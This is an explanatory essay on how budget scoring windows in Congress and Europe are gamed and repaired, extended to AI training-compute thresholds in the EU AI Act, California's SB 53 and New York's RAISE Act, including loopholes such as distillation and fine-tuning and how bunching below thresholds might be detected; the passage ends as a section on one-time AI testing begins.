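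In 1993 the Senate added its own, longer test. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, in *Administration's Argument Against Pay-As-You-Go for Tax Cuts Does Not Withstand Scrutiny*, a bill could not increase the deficit in its first year, in the first five years together, or in the second five years together. This kept drafters from paying for a tax cut in year three with savings in year nine, but they could still pay for it with savings in year five. Auerbach points out that such a delay reduces the real burden of the offset, because the rule counted a dollar the same in every year while the economy grew. If the economy grows by 5 percent a year in cash terms, a $100 billion tax increase in year five is about 14 percent smaller, relative to the economy, than a $100 billion tax cut in year two.

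Today's congressional windows mostly move forward with each new budget. The official score of the 2025 tax law covered 2025 to 2034, and the first budget resolution of 2026 covered 2026 to 2035. This solves the problem of the shrinking horizon, because each year's laws are scored over a full window.

Rolling dates are less reliable when a government applies them to its own forecast of the deficit. In 2010 Britain's finance minister, George Osborne, set a target that the current budget (revenue minus day-to-day spending), adjusted for the state of the economy, should balance by the end of a rolling five-year forecast. Each year the target date moved a year later, so the government could keep promising restraint in the fifth year without ever having to deliver it.

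Fuel duty, the tax on petrol and diesel, is the best-known example. British governments' stated policy has been to raise the duty each year with inflation. The Office for Budget Responsibility has to base its official forecasts on stated policy, much as CBO has to use the law as written. But the main rate stayed at 57.95 pence a litre from March 2011 until March 2022, when the government cut it by 5 pence. No planned increase for inflation took effect between the 2011 freeze and the end of 2025.

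Suppose the duty is 50 pence and inflation is 4 percent. The forecast then assumes this rate in year five:

50 pence × 1.04⁵ ≈ 60.8 pence

If the government cancels only next year's increase, the forecast rate for year five falls to 58.5 pence. The government must absorb the 2.3 pence loss, but it can still count on 8.5 pence of increases it may never carry out. A year later, the duty is still 50 pence, the target is again five years away, and the forecast again assumes 60.8 pence. If the target year had stayed fixed, the government could have promised only four more increases, then three, and finally none.

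Governments kept cancelling a single year's increase for inflation while leaving the later ones in the forecast. This is suspicious because announcing a permanent freeze would have described their policy more accurately but made the 2010 target harder to meet. However, the annual increases were not introduced to meet that target, and every government that cancelled one also wanted to please drivers.

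The British rules adopted in 2024 use a fixed date and then a rolling one. The finance minister, Rachel Reeves, set 2029–30 as the year in which the current budget must balance. Once that year becomes the third year of the forecast, in fiscal year 2026–27, the target moves forward annually to stay three years ahead. In the fuel duty example, a three-year horizon would let the government count 6.2 pence of future increases instead of 10.8. Reeves's November 2025 budget extended the 5 pence cut again, until the end of August 2026. It also scheduled staged increases to reverse the cut by March 2027, followed by annual increases for inflation.

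## The repairs that legislatures, budget offices and statisticians adopted

Legislatures and statisticians have mostly preferred narrow repairs. Some change what the measure counts, and others make scorekeepers look beyond the tenth year. Changing the length of the budget window, or the weight given to each year, would instead alter every score.

### Changing what the measure counts

When Congress revived PAYGO as a law in 2010, it excluded certain timing shifts from the scorecards. According to an explanation printed in the Congressional Record (2010), the purpose was "to prevent gaming the PAYGO scorecard". The *Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010* defines a timing shift as delaying mandatory spending from year ten to year eleven, or bringing revenue forward from year eleven to year ten. Moving a hospital payment from September 30 to October 1 at the end of year ten would fit the definition,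 as would moving a corporate tax payment the other way.

The definition doesn't cover spending cuts that Congress pulls forward into year ten, as it did with Medicare in 2015. It is less clear whether the law covered that year's $2.6 billion shift in pension premiums. The budget counts these premiums as offsetting receipts, which are payments from the public that are subtracted from spending instead of added to revenue. The statute's definition mentions only revenue, but the explanation in the Congressional Record also lists offsetting receipts, so the answer could depend on which text is applied.

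CRFB proposes extending the exclusion to any policy that moves spending cuts from year eleven to year ten. That would still not cover shifts between years five and six, which affect the five-year scorecard. The exclusion also applies only to PAYGO, so a bill's ordinary score still includes the shifted money.

The Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990 made the date of a payment almost irrelevant to how the budget records the cost of federal loans and guarantees. Until the early 1990s, the budget recorded them in cash. A direct loan counted as spending in full when the government paid it out, even if nearly every borrower would repay. A guarantee, under which a bank lends and the government pays if the borrower defaults, showed no cost until defaults began. Drafters could therefore help borrowers through guarantees and leave the cost to later budgets. Under the Act, the budget records the present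 value of what the government expects to pay and receive over the life of the loan, apart from administrative costs.

Suppose the government lends $1,000 million for ten years at 4 percent, which is also its own borrowing rate. The borrowers will owe $1,480 million at the end, but the government expects a tenth of that never to arrive:

Cost of the loan = $1,000 million − (90% × $1,480 million) ÷ 1.04¹⁰ ≈ $100 million

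Cost of guaranteeing the same loan = (10% × $1,480 million) ÷ 1.04¹⁰ ≈ $100 million

On a cash basis, the first-year cost would have been $1,000 million for the loan and nothing for the guarantee.

This removed the artificial advantage of guarantees but made the budget depend on forecasts of repayment many years ahead. The Education Department first expected the direct student loans made from 1997 to 2021 to earn the government $114 billion. By 2021 it expected them to cost $197 billion, partly because of later policy changes such as the pandemic pause on repayments. Economists also disagree about the discount rate, as they do for Roth accounts. The official method uses the Treasury's borrowing rate, which leaves out what private lenders would charge for risk. As a result, some loan programs appear to make a profit that Congress can use as an offset. CBO publishes alternative estimates that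 include a charge for risk.

CRFB suggests present-value scoring as one option for legislation in general. If the calculation also covered the years after the window, the 2015 premium shift would have been worth about $9 million instead of $2.6 billion, and the Roth provision of 2006 would have scored as a loss. But scorekeepers would have to forecast much more for a permanent tax cut than for a loan, because a loan's contract sets a repayment schedule and an end date.

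European statisticians made a similar change to how they counted pension deals like the one France used in 1997. Before the change, other governments had copied the method. At the end of 2011, Portugal took over part of its banks' pension funds and received assets worth about €6 billion, roughly 3.5 percent of GDP. It then reported a deficit of a little over 4 percent, below the 5.9 percent limit it had agreed with its international lenders.

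Under the European System of Accounts 2010, which EU countries adopted in 2014, a government records such a lump sum as an advance payment. Suppose it receives €5 billion and takes on pensions that will cost €250 million a year for 20 years. Leaving interest aside, the old method cut the first year's deficit by €5 billion and added €250 million to each later one. The new method leaves the first year's deficit unchanged, and each year the government records €250 million of the advance as revenue, which offsets the pensions it pays.

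The government can still use the €5 billion to pay down its official debt, which excludes the obligation created by the advance. But the debt now falls without a matching fall in the deficit, so the deal appears in the stock-flow adjustment, where von Hagen and Wolff's method would now detect it. The repair stopped governments from lowering their deficits this way, but it came 17 years after France had done so to help qualify for the euro.

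### Looking past the tenth year

The Senate allows a point of order against any bill that would add more than $5 billion to deficits in any of the four decades after the ten-year budget window (Lynch, 2019, *Long-Term Budgeting within the Congressional Budget Process*). Waiving it takes 60 votes. CBO must state in its cost estimates whether a bill would exceed this limit.

The rule addresses slow phase-ins and costs that outgrow their offsets. It also avoids part of the forecasting problem, because CBO only has to judge whether a bill exceeds the limit, not by how much. An analyst may not know whether a permanent tax cut will cost $3 trillion or $6 trillion in the 2050s and still be sure that it will cost more than $5 billion. The limit is also strict, at an average of $500 million a year. If the economy grows by 4 percent a year in cash terms, $500 million in 40 years will be the same share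 of the economy as about $100 million today.

Drafters can still satisfy the rule with a sunset, because a tax cut that expires in year eight adds nothing to the deficit in year 15. CRFB notes that the rule may also allow timing shifts of less than $5 billion. The rule doesn't cover Social Security, which is budgeted separately. And because it comes from a budget resolution, Congress could repeal it by simple majority in a later one. CRFB recommends writing the rule into law and extending it to the House.

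The House had its own version from 2011, but it applied only to mandatory spending, so a tax cut with large costs in later years could pass. According to Lynch, the House later lowered the limit from $5 billion to $2.5 billion, and by 2019 the rule was no longer in effect.

Some health policies have the opposite timing problem. A gene therapy may cost a lot upfront but prevent decades of treatment, so a ten-year score can make it look more expensive than it is. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) told House members in *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026) that it was building its capacity to analyze such treatments over longer periods. It has already studied gene therapy for sickle cell disease, wider treatment of hepatitis C, and Medicare coverage of anti-obesity drugs. Its method starts with the federal share of the treatment's cost, subtracts any savings from better health, and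 then accounts for longer lives. People who live longer may pay more tax, but they also collect Social Security and Medicare for longer, so a longer estimate won't always make prevention look better. CBO supplements the ten-year score with present-value estimates on request, where practicable.

CBO also shows how its figures would change under different assumptions. It used to publish an "alternative fiscal scenario" in which Congress extended major expiring policies. When a bill renews a program that the baseline already assumes will continue, CBO typically reports the cost both with and without that assumption, as it did for a 2018 farm bill. CBO calculated that the assumptions it must make that depart from current law added $3.1 trillion, before interest, to the ten-year deficits in its January 2025 baseline. Apart from those about expiring programs, the largest such assumption is that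 Social Security will keep paying full benefits after its retirement trust fund runs out.

No budget rule depends on these extra figures, but they can still influence a vote. CBO's estimate of a permanent Build Back Better bill did not affect whether the bill met its limits, but it provided an official figure for the costs that Manchin complained were hidden.

### Three proposals and their side effects

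CRFB has proposed three further changes, none of which Congress has enacted. One would require bills to be fully offset over years six to ten, as well as over the first five years and all ten. A stricter version would bar bills from increasing the deficit in year ten. The third would have CBO score temporary policies as permanent unless the law provides otherwise.

The table applies them to four invented bills. Each bill balances exactly over ten years under ordinary scoring. A plus sign means a higher deficit.

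| Bill | Years six to ten | Year ten | Ten-year total if temporary policies score as permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax cut rising from $10 billion to $100 billion a year, with a $55 billion annual offset | +$125 billion | +$45 billion | $0 |
| Tax cut of $100 billion a year that expires after year five, with a $50 billion annual offset | −$250 billion | −$50 billion | +$500 billion |
| Tax cut of $50 billion a year, with offsets of $250 billion in each of years nine and ten | −$250 billion | −$200 billion | $0 |
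| Permanent spending of $50 billion a year, with a $100 billion annual tax increase that expires after year five | +$250 billion | +$50 billion | −$500 billion |

A test of years six to ten catches both the phase-in and the temporary offset. It would have caught the 2014 House bill that used a five-year delay of the insurance mandate to pay for higher doctors' fees. The test needs only figures that CBO already publishes, as CRFB points out. The Senate's PAYGO rule included such a test in 1993, but the version Lynch describes checks only the first year or two, roughly the first five years, and roughly the first ten.

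The main objection is that the test rewards promises of late savings. In the third bill, savings in years nine and ten easily cover the cost of years six to eight, and a later Congress would have eight years to cancel them. The test also misses costs that begin after year ten.

A test of year ten alone would have caught the 2001 estate tax repeal, which cost $54 billion in the last year of its window. But it would have the same weakness as the one-year targets of the 1980s. Moving a receipt from year eleven to year ten would help a bill pass, and a tax cut that expired after year nine would have no cost in year ten. The test would also depend on the forecast for year ten, which is usually the least certain in the window.

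Scoring temporary policies as permanent is the only one of the three repairs that stops legislators from lowering a policy's official cost by giving it an expiration date. Perkins proposed a version for tax breaks in *Breaking the Spell of Tax Budget Magic* (2014). Under her rule, a tax break that costs $5 billion if it lasts two years and $35 billion if it lasts ten would score at $35 billion in either case. By 2014, Congress had extended the research tax credit 15 times since 1981, each time for a short period at a small official cost.

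The objection is that some policies really are temporary. If Congress offered two years of tax relief after a hurricane, it would need offsets for eight more years in which nobody received the relief. Perkins would therefore exempt emergencies and "temporary challenges", limit how often Congress could use the second exemption, and require the offsets for such measures to occur while the measures are in force. But this would give drafters a reason to describe ordinary tax breaks as responses to temporary challenges.

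As the last row of the table shows, if the rule also covered temporary tax increases, the score would include revenue that nobody would ever pay. Perkins avoids this by limiting her rule to tax breaks. A policy that is scored as permanent also remains in the baseline, so Congress could later claim savings by canceling something that was about to end anyway. CRFB lists a similar gimmick, in which budgets counted planned reductions in war spending as savings.

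CRFB adds that CBO should apply the rule only to new laws, because otherwise some costs would never appear in any score. The Senate's 2025 baseline had that effect on the 2017 tax cuts.

CBO could estimate how likely a renewal is, rather than counting it fully or not at all. It declines to do this for Congress, but it does something similar for regulations. When an administration formally proposes one, CBO typically includes half of its estimated effect in the baseline until the outcome is clear. Assuming that every sunset has an even chance of renewal would be crude, but it would halve the reward for adding one, and analysts would not have to judge whether a sponsor is sincere.

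### How well the rules held

Congress has often abandoned or rewritten its budget rules once they began to constrain it. According to Sarin, the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 led to significant automatic cuts only once. In other years Congress avoided the cuts with accounting devices, rescinded them or overrode them by law. The act would have required cuts of 50 percent for fiscal 1991, with many programs exempt, but Congress replaced it.

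The replacements solved some problems and created others. Under the 1985 act, a more optimistic economic forecast could bring the projected deficit closer to its target without any change in policy. The 1990 rules judged new laws against a baseline, so neither a recession nor an optimistic forecast determined whether cuts were required. But the rules also gave legislators a reason to push costs past the fifth year. The Byrd rule discouraged costs after the budget window, which encouraged sunsets. According to CRS, senators used it to make sure that the tax bills of 1999 and 2000 contained sunsets.

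In 2003 congressional leaders wrote the budget resolution to keep the Byrd rule from limiting their tax cuts. They wanted cuts of up to $550 billion, but a majority of senators opposed more than $350 billion. If the resolution had given the Senate's tax committee a $350 billion limit, a later compromise with the House above that amount could have violated the rule. The leaders therefore set the limit at $550 billion in both chambers and added a separate 60-vote barrier at $350 billion, which applied to the Senate's first version of the bill but not to the final compromise. The rule would then have allowed a larger cut, but the law still came in at $350 billion because a few senators refused to vote for more.

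Statutory PAYGO has the weakest record. It has produced no automatic cuts, and its scorecards have omitted trillions of dollars. Representative Andrew Clyde, in a written question to CBO, compared this to running up a credit card bill every year and shredding the statement.

The Byrd rule has a much stronger record. From 1985 to September 2022, 73 of 83 objections under it succeeded and 60 of 69 attempts to waive it failed. Between 2016 and the end of that period, all 13 objections succeeded at least in part and all 12 waiver attempts failed. In 23 of the 60 failed attempts, at least 51 senators voted for the waiver. Some may have voted for it knowing it would fail, but these votes are good evidence that the rule stopped provisions a majority was willing to support.

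The rule also changed bills before they reached a vote. In 1993 Senate staff removed from that year's deficit-reduction bill more than 150 items that might have violated the rule. Representative Dan Rostenkowski, who chaired the House tax committee, complained that this took over 80 pages out of the Medicare title alone. House Budget Committee staff said the rule encouraged counterproductive drafting. Much of the deleted text had no direct effect on spending or revenue, so the episode shows that the rule kept unrelated material out of budget bills, but it is weaker evidence that the rule prevented gaming of the window.

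Drafters followed the letter of the rule on costs after the window by adding sunsets, but the sunsets still affected policy. The 2001 tax cuts for the highest earners expired at the end of 2012, and opponents could keep them from returning by refusing to renew them. If the cuts had been permanent, opponents would have needed to pass a repeal. Auerbach's finding that the annual targets changed the timing of deficit reduction also suggests that rules influence what Congress writes, though not always as intended.

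A likely reason the Byrd rule lasted while PAYGO did not is that the minority party gains from enforcing it, since a successful objection removes a provision the majority wants. PAYGO's automatic cuts would fall on programs such as Medicare that both parties want to protect, so neither gains much by letting them happen. The 60-vote requirement can't fully explain the difference, because the 2017 exemption from PAYGO also had to clear that threshold. In 2025, when the majority wanted to make the 2017 tax cuts permanent, it left the Byrd rule in place and changed the baseline.

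### Sarin's objection to relying on scores

Sarin's main criticism is that Congress skews its decisions by giving too much weight to a single, narrow number. It would apply even if nobody gamed a score.

Part of the problem is false precision. JCT estimated that raising the top tax rate on long-term capital gains to 25 percent would bring in $123 billion over ten years. That estimate depends on how many investors would postpone selling their assets to avoid the higher rate. Sarin recalculated it using a range of responses from published research and found that the increase could raise $409 billion if investors responded weakly, or lose about $1 billion if they responded strongly. The uncertainty about one provision can therefore be far larger than many of the gimmicks that critics object to. A rule with an exact limit ignores that uncertainty, which is why moving $2.6 billion across a date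 can matter.

Scores also leave out most of the benefits a policy is meant to produce. Sarin calls the process "cost-benefit analysis without the benefit analysis". The score of a larger child tax credit shows the lost revenue but not the fall in child poverty. A preschool program costs money now, but the children who attend won't pay taxes on their earnings until long after the window closes. She adds that scorekeepers now count the effects of major tax bills on economic growth but seldom do the same for spending. In her view, these practices favor tax cuts and small government over long-term public investment, even though the scorekeepers are neutral.

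Sarin would have scorekeepers produce estimates over 20 or 50 years by default when a policy is likely to have important effects after the first decade. Members of Congress can already request longer estimates, but they might do so only when they expect the results to help them. She would also extend growth estimates to spending bills and have CBO report more about who benefits.

Her capital gains example makes the first proposal harder to carry out. If ten-year estimates of a familiar tax vary this much, 50-year estimates of a new program will vary more. She answers that analysts can often tell the direction of a long-term effect when they can't tell its size. The Senate's four-decade rule relies on the same idea, but it counts only deficits.

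Her claim of political bias is only partly convincing. The window leaves out the later returns of preschool, but it also left out the later costs of Build Back Better's preschool program, which the bill funded for only six years. Existing baseline rules also make it easier to renew many older spending programs than to renew a temporary tax cut. The window seems to favor any policy with early gains and late costs, and tax cuts are often easier to write that way than public investments.

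Counting benefits would give drafters something new to game. A sponsor could design a program around the future gains to which the official model assigned the highest value, and nobody could check those gains until decades after the vote. The risk would be greatest if Congress let estimated benefits count toward a budget limit. Drafters would have less reason to game estimates published in a separate report that didn't count toward any limit, but Congress could ignore that report more easily. Sarin leaves open whether a new office should estimate benefits or whether scorekeepers should, though they already struggle to keep up with requests.

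## Training-compute thresholds in AI law

Several AI laws use compute thresholds much as budget rules use dollar limits. A developer can estimate a model's training compute fairly closely from its own plans, while scorekeepers have to estimate a bill's effects years ahead. But the compute total still depends on which operations count, just as a budget score depends on which years count.

### The thresholds in December 2026

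Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, like the language models behind chatbots. It presumes that such a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The act classes a model with these capabilities as a systemic risk. Its developer must test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from hackers. These duties have applied since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

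A developer must notify the Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of its model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it finds the model's capabilities or impact equivalent.

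The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add two further thresholds. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It generally treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The developer must then document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A chess program trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would not qualify, because it can only play chess.

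The other threshold applies to companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the model's original training compute. If the company can't find or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says most fine-tuning falls below the threshold.

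California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Under the text archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), every developer above that threshold must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year must publish and follow a safety framework that includes capability thresholds, publish summaries of their risk assessments, and regularly report to the state on risks from using their models internally. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that most of the law's requirements apply only above both thresholds. Affiliated companies' revenue counts toward the $500 million, so a developer can't avoid the heavier duties by dividing its sales among subsidiaries.

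New York's RAISE Act uses nearly the same definitions (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's notice *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

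| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP, as a guide | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP, as a presumption | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Public report on each model, incident reports; above $500 million in revenue, also a safety framework and risk assessments |
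| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10²⁶ operations | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports |

The 10²⁶ figure comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers of models above the threshold to report to the federal government, including on the results of safety tests. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that no known model had passed the threshold at the end of 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

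### Why the counting rule matters

For many language models, developers can estimate training compute with a simple formula from the Commission's guidelines:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or parts of words in the training text. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 13.3 trillion tokens, and later trains it on 5 trillion more:

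Original run = 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.33 × 10¹³ ≈ 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Later training = 6 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10¹² = 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The original run and the later training are each below the EU's systemic-risk threshold, but together they come to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above it. The table shows how four counting rules would treat a model with these proportions, whatever the threshold.

| Rule for later training | Compute counted, as a share of the threshold | Covered? |
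|---|---|---|
| Never count it | 80% | No |
| Count it only if the original model had already passed the threshold (a California bill vetoed in 2024) | 80% | No |
| Count it if it exceeds 15 percent of the original run (proposed by Pistillo and Villalobos) | 110% | Yes |
| Count all of the developer's own later training (EU guidelines, California, New York) | 110% | Yes |

The rule in the last row counts the compute from everything a developer does to a model toward one total. This prevents a gap like the one in the scoring of the 2017 tax cuts, where neither of the two scores covered the later years.

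The total is less certain if a different company does the later training. In the example, that company would use 37.5 percent as much compute as the original training. This is more than a third, so the EU guidelines would treat it as the developer of the modified model. Under the guidelines, developers should also count the compute behind any existing model they build on, so the total would again be 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the second company instead used only 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the total would still pass the threshold, at 1.05 × 10²⁵, but the company would have used only 31 percent as much compute as the original training. By the Commission's usual criteria, neither company would have the duties that come with a systemic-risk model. The Commission could still act, because the one-third rule is only a guide and the Commission can itself designate models as posing systemic risk.

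The guidelines also allow estimates to be off by up to 30 percent, so a developer could report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.1 × 10²⁵.

### Four gaps in the definitions

Pistillo and Villalobos wrote while the 2023 order was still in force and before the Commission had issued its guidelines. They identified four areas where a model could become more capable without a matching increase in the compute that counted toward the legal thresholds, and proposed a legal fix for each.

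**Fine-tuning.** Developers fine-tune a model by training it further on specially chosen data. The 2023 order didn't say whether this counted. Pistillo and Villalobos would count it once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute. They based this figure on a scaling law, a formula fitted to past training runs that relates compute to a model's prediction error. They took a 2 percent fall in error as the smallest improvement they could detect reliably:

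Compute needed = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the original

They preferred a minimum to counting all modifications because fine-tuning is usually cheap, often below 1 percent of the original cost, and extremely common. One website hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. But their rule would miss a technique they cite that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute. California and New York set no minimum, but they limit the burden by applying their laws only to companies that have themselves used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold.

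The most familiar way to reuse an existing model is distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of an older and usually larger "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse can cut the training compute needed by a factor of up to ten. They suggest covering any model whose teacher is above the threshold, or lowering the threshold tenfold for models built through reuse.

The tenfold figure is probably too high for a general rule. It is based partly on how much smaller the new models were, and a smaller model may not match its teacher. In one comparison, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction.

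The Commission's guidelines take the opposite approach. Developers must count the compute they use to generate private training data, including any data they discard, but not the compute that trained the teacher. Neither New York's definition nor California's mentions distillation. A developer that keeps a very large teacher model in-house still has duties in California, because the law covers anyone who has trained a model above the threshold. However, the developer would not have to publish a report on a smaller distilled model that it sold.

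In model expansion, a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and continues training, which takes less compute than training a model of the new size from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos put the saving at between 20 and 76 percent. They propose halving the threshold for expanded models, or cutting it to a fifth to allow for the largest savings. The EU guidelines now explicitly count the compute used to train the existing parameters, so a developer can't count only the expansion, but they don't adjust for the saving.

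A model can often give better answers if it uses more computation on each request, for example by producing many attempts and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more computation per request can substitute for about 100 times more training compute. The laws they examined did not count this extra computation. They would convert it into an equivalent amount of training, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could count as if it had used 10²⁶. They acknowledge that the extra computation makes every answer more expensive, which may limit how often developers rely on it. Developers and customers can also change the amount of computation after release, so the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another.

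The proposed fixes for reuse, expansion and heavier use all replace a count of compute with an estimate of how much the developer would otherwise have needed. The 1990 reform of federal loan accounting similarly replaced a count with an estimate, and the student loan forecasts made under it were badly wrong.

### Is there evidence of gaming?

Pistillo and Villalobos describe what developers could do, but they name no developer that has used these techniques to avoid a legal duty. They also quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who argued in 2024 that the EU threshold gives developers a reason to stay under it without making their models any less dangerous. Her argument is also a prediction, whereas in budgeting the moved dates appear in the text of laws such as the 2015 change to pension premiums.

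Tax economists have a method for detecting this kind of behavior when they can't observe motives. Suppose businesses must register for a tax once their annual sales pass $100,000. If owners ignored the threshold, the number of businesses would change smoothly as sales increased. Economists fit a curve to the businesses well away from the threshold, and use it to predict how many should have sales just below it:

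Excess = businesses observed just below the threshold − businesses predicted there

If the curve predicts 1,000 businesses just below the threshold and there are 1,400, with a shortage just above it, then about 400 owners have probably held down their sales or hidden some of them. Economists call this excess "bunching". They can use it to show that the threshold changed behavior, but not to identify which owners responded.

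The method works best with thousands of cases, and AI has far fewer. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports estimates that about 30 publicly available models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by April 2025, and only two had passed 10²⁶. Suppose 40 models lay between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. About four of them would fall between 8 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵. Seven or more would fall there by chance about one time in ten, so even nearly twice the expected number would be weak evidence of gaming.

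Many developers also don't disclose their training compute, and outsiders' estimates may be too rough to tell whether a model is above the threshold. The Commission has better figures for models above 10²⁵, because developers must include their compute estimates when they notify it. But a study of bunching also needs figures for models just below the threshold, whose developers don't have to notify anyone. The EU's AI Office can request technical documentation from many of those developers, though some open-source developers are exempt.

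The evidence may improve as the number of models grows. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would pass 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. A change in the threshold would be even more informative. If models clustered just below the old threshold and later ones clustered just below the new one, the pattern would be unlikely to be chance. Auerbach's study of Congress relied on a similar change, when multi-year rules replaced annual deficit targets.

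### Cutting compute for commercial reasons

A model just below a threshold doesn't prove that its developer gamed the rule, because developers have ordinary reasons to use less training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos note that most models depart from the theoretically most efficient mix of model size and training data for engineering or economic reasons. For instance, a smaller model costs less to run each time a customer uses it.

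Suppose a developer planned to train a model with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP but uses 9 × 10²⁴ instead. If it did so to make the model cheaper to run, it would probably have made the same cut under a legal threshold of 10²⁴ or 10²⁶. By the practical test for gaming, the threshold did not cause the cut, even though the developer avoids the heavier duties.

Now suppose the developer made the cut to avoid those duties and accepted a weaker model. The threshold caused the cut, but the cut also reduced the model's capability, which the threshold is meant to track. This case is closer to that of the committee that trimmed a benefit to fit its budget limit. The safety gain may be tiny, though, because under the scaling law behind the 15 percent rule, the model's prediction error would be only about 4 percent higher.

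A developer would be gaming the threshold if it cut training compute to avoid the duties and then used distillation to recover the lost capability. Its measured compute would fall, but the model would be as capable as before. Distillation also saves money, so a developer could have both motives and truthfully cite only the commercial one. Outsiders would need internal documents, such as successive training plans, to tell whether the developer also meant to avoid the duties. The Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before a large training run and to document their assumptions. Those records could show whether planned compute fell after lawyers reviewed the plan, much as preliminary scores could show why a committee delayed a benefit.

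The largest developers are probably the least tempted to cut training compute to avoid regulation. Kumar and Manning list Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023 in their data, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Google would have had to cut that run by four-fifths to get down to the EU threshold, a large reduction to make just to avoid tests and reports. Smaller developers with models near the threshold have more to gain from a modest cut.

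### The debate over compute as a proxy

The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but considers it the most suitable basis for a threshold at present. Compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number, which developers can estimate before training begins. *Recital 111*, in the Commission's published text, adds that the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only after release. A rule based on that information would often apply too late to require precautions before release.

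California's legislature also valued measures that are simple and available early. Under SB 53, when the state's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell before training if they will be covered, whether the rule is simple to apply, and whether outsiders can verify which developers are covered.

Training compute is hard to fake because it requires so much equipment. The Commission's guidelines give a way to calculate it from hardware:

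Training compute = number of chips × time × top speed × share of top speed achieved

By this formula, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40 percent of their top speed would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. An operation of that size leaves purchase records, rental contracts and electricity bills. These would help an inspector check a developer's figure, though they can't show which model the chips were training.

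Supporters generally defend compute thresholds as a first filter, not as a measure of danger. Pistillo and Villalobos describe them as a way to select models for closer attention, such as testing. They also value that the thresholds affect few developers. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is estimated to cost about $100 million, so a threshold that high leaves out individuals and most small organizations.

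The EU's threshold fits this defense better than California's, because the Commission can designate a dangerous model below it and exempt a harmless one above it. SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a model just below that number falls outside the law however capable it is.

Critics argue that compute misses much of what makes a model capable. The computer scientist Sara Hooker wrote in 2024 that many techniques "dramatically improve performance" without adding to the compute counted toward thresholds. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's earlier bill that year, he questioned whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations needed to develop a model or on the model's actual risks. The legislature acknowledged part of this objection in SB 53's findings, writing that models from smaller companies, or models behind the leading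 edge, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and require further legislation.

Efficiency gains would weaken a fixed threshold even if nobody gamed it. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP can do what once took 10²⁵ FLOP. Every developer benefits, including those that have never considered the threshold, so a regulator that saw capable models below it could mistake ordinary progress for gaming.

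Critics also complain that the EU threshold now covers too many models. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which keep improving, but the threshold stays fixed at 10²⁵ FLOP. The act therefore presumes that some models match the most advanced ones when they are well behind.

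These complaints call for opposite changes. Lowering the threshold would include more of the efficient models that Hooker worries about, but it would also add many ordinary ones, and raising it would do the reverse. Kumar and Manning examine a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far, covering every model within a factor of ten of it. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 newly covered models a year through 2028. That would keep the regulator's workload steady, but a model as dangerous as one covered today could fall outside the rule a few years later simply because another company had trained something much larger.

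## AI tests carried out at one moment

A compute threshold determines which developers must test their models, but not how long the tests last or when developers must repeat them. A test result describes one version of a model with the tools it had at the time, and it reflects only what the testers could learn before their access ended. Congress sets the end of its budget window openly, while the equivalent limit in AI depends on release schedules, contracts with outside evaluators and the date of the next test.

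### When developers have to test

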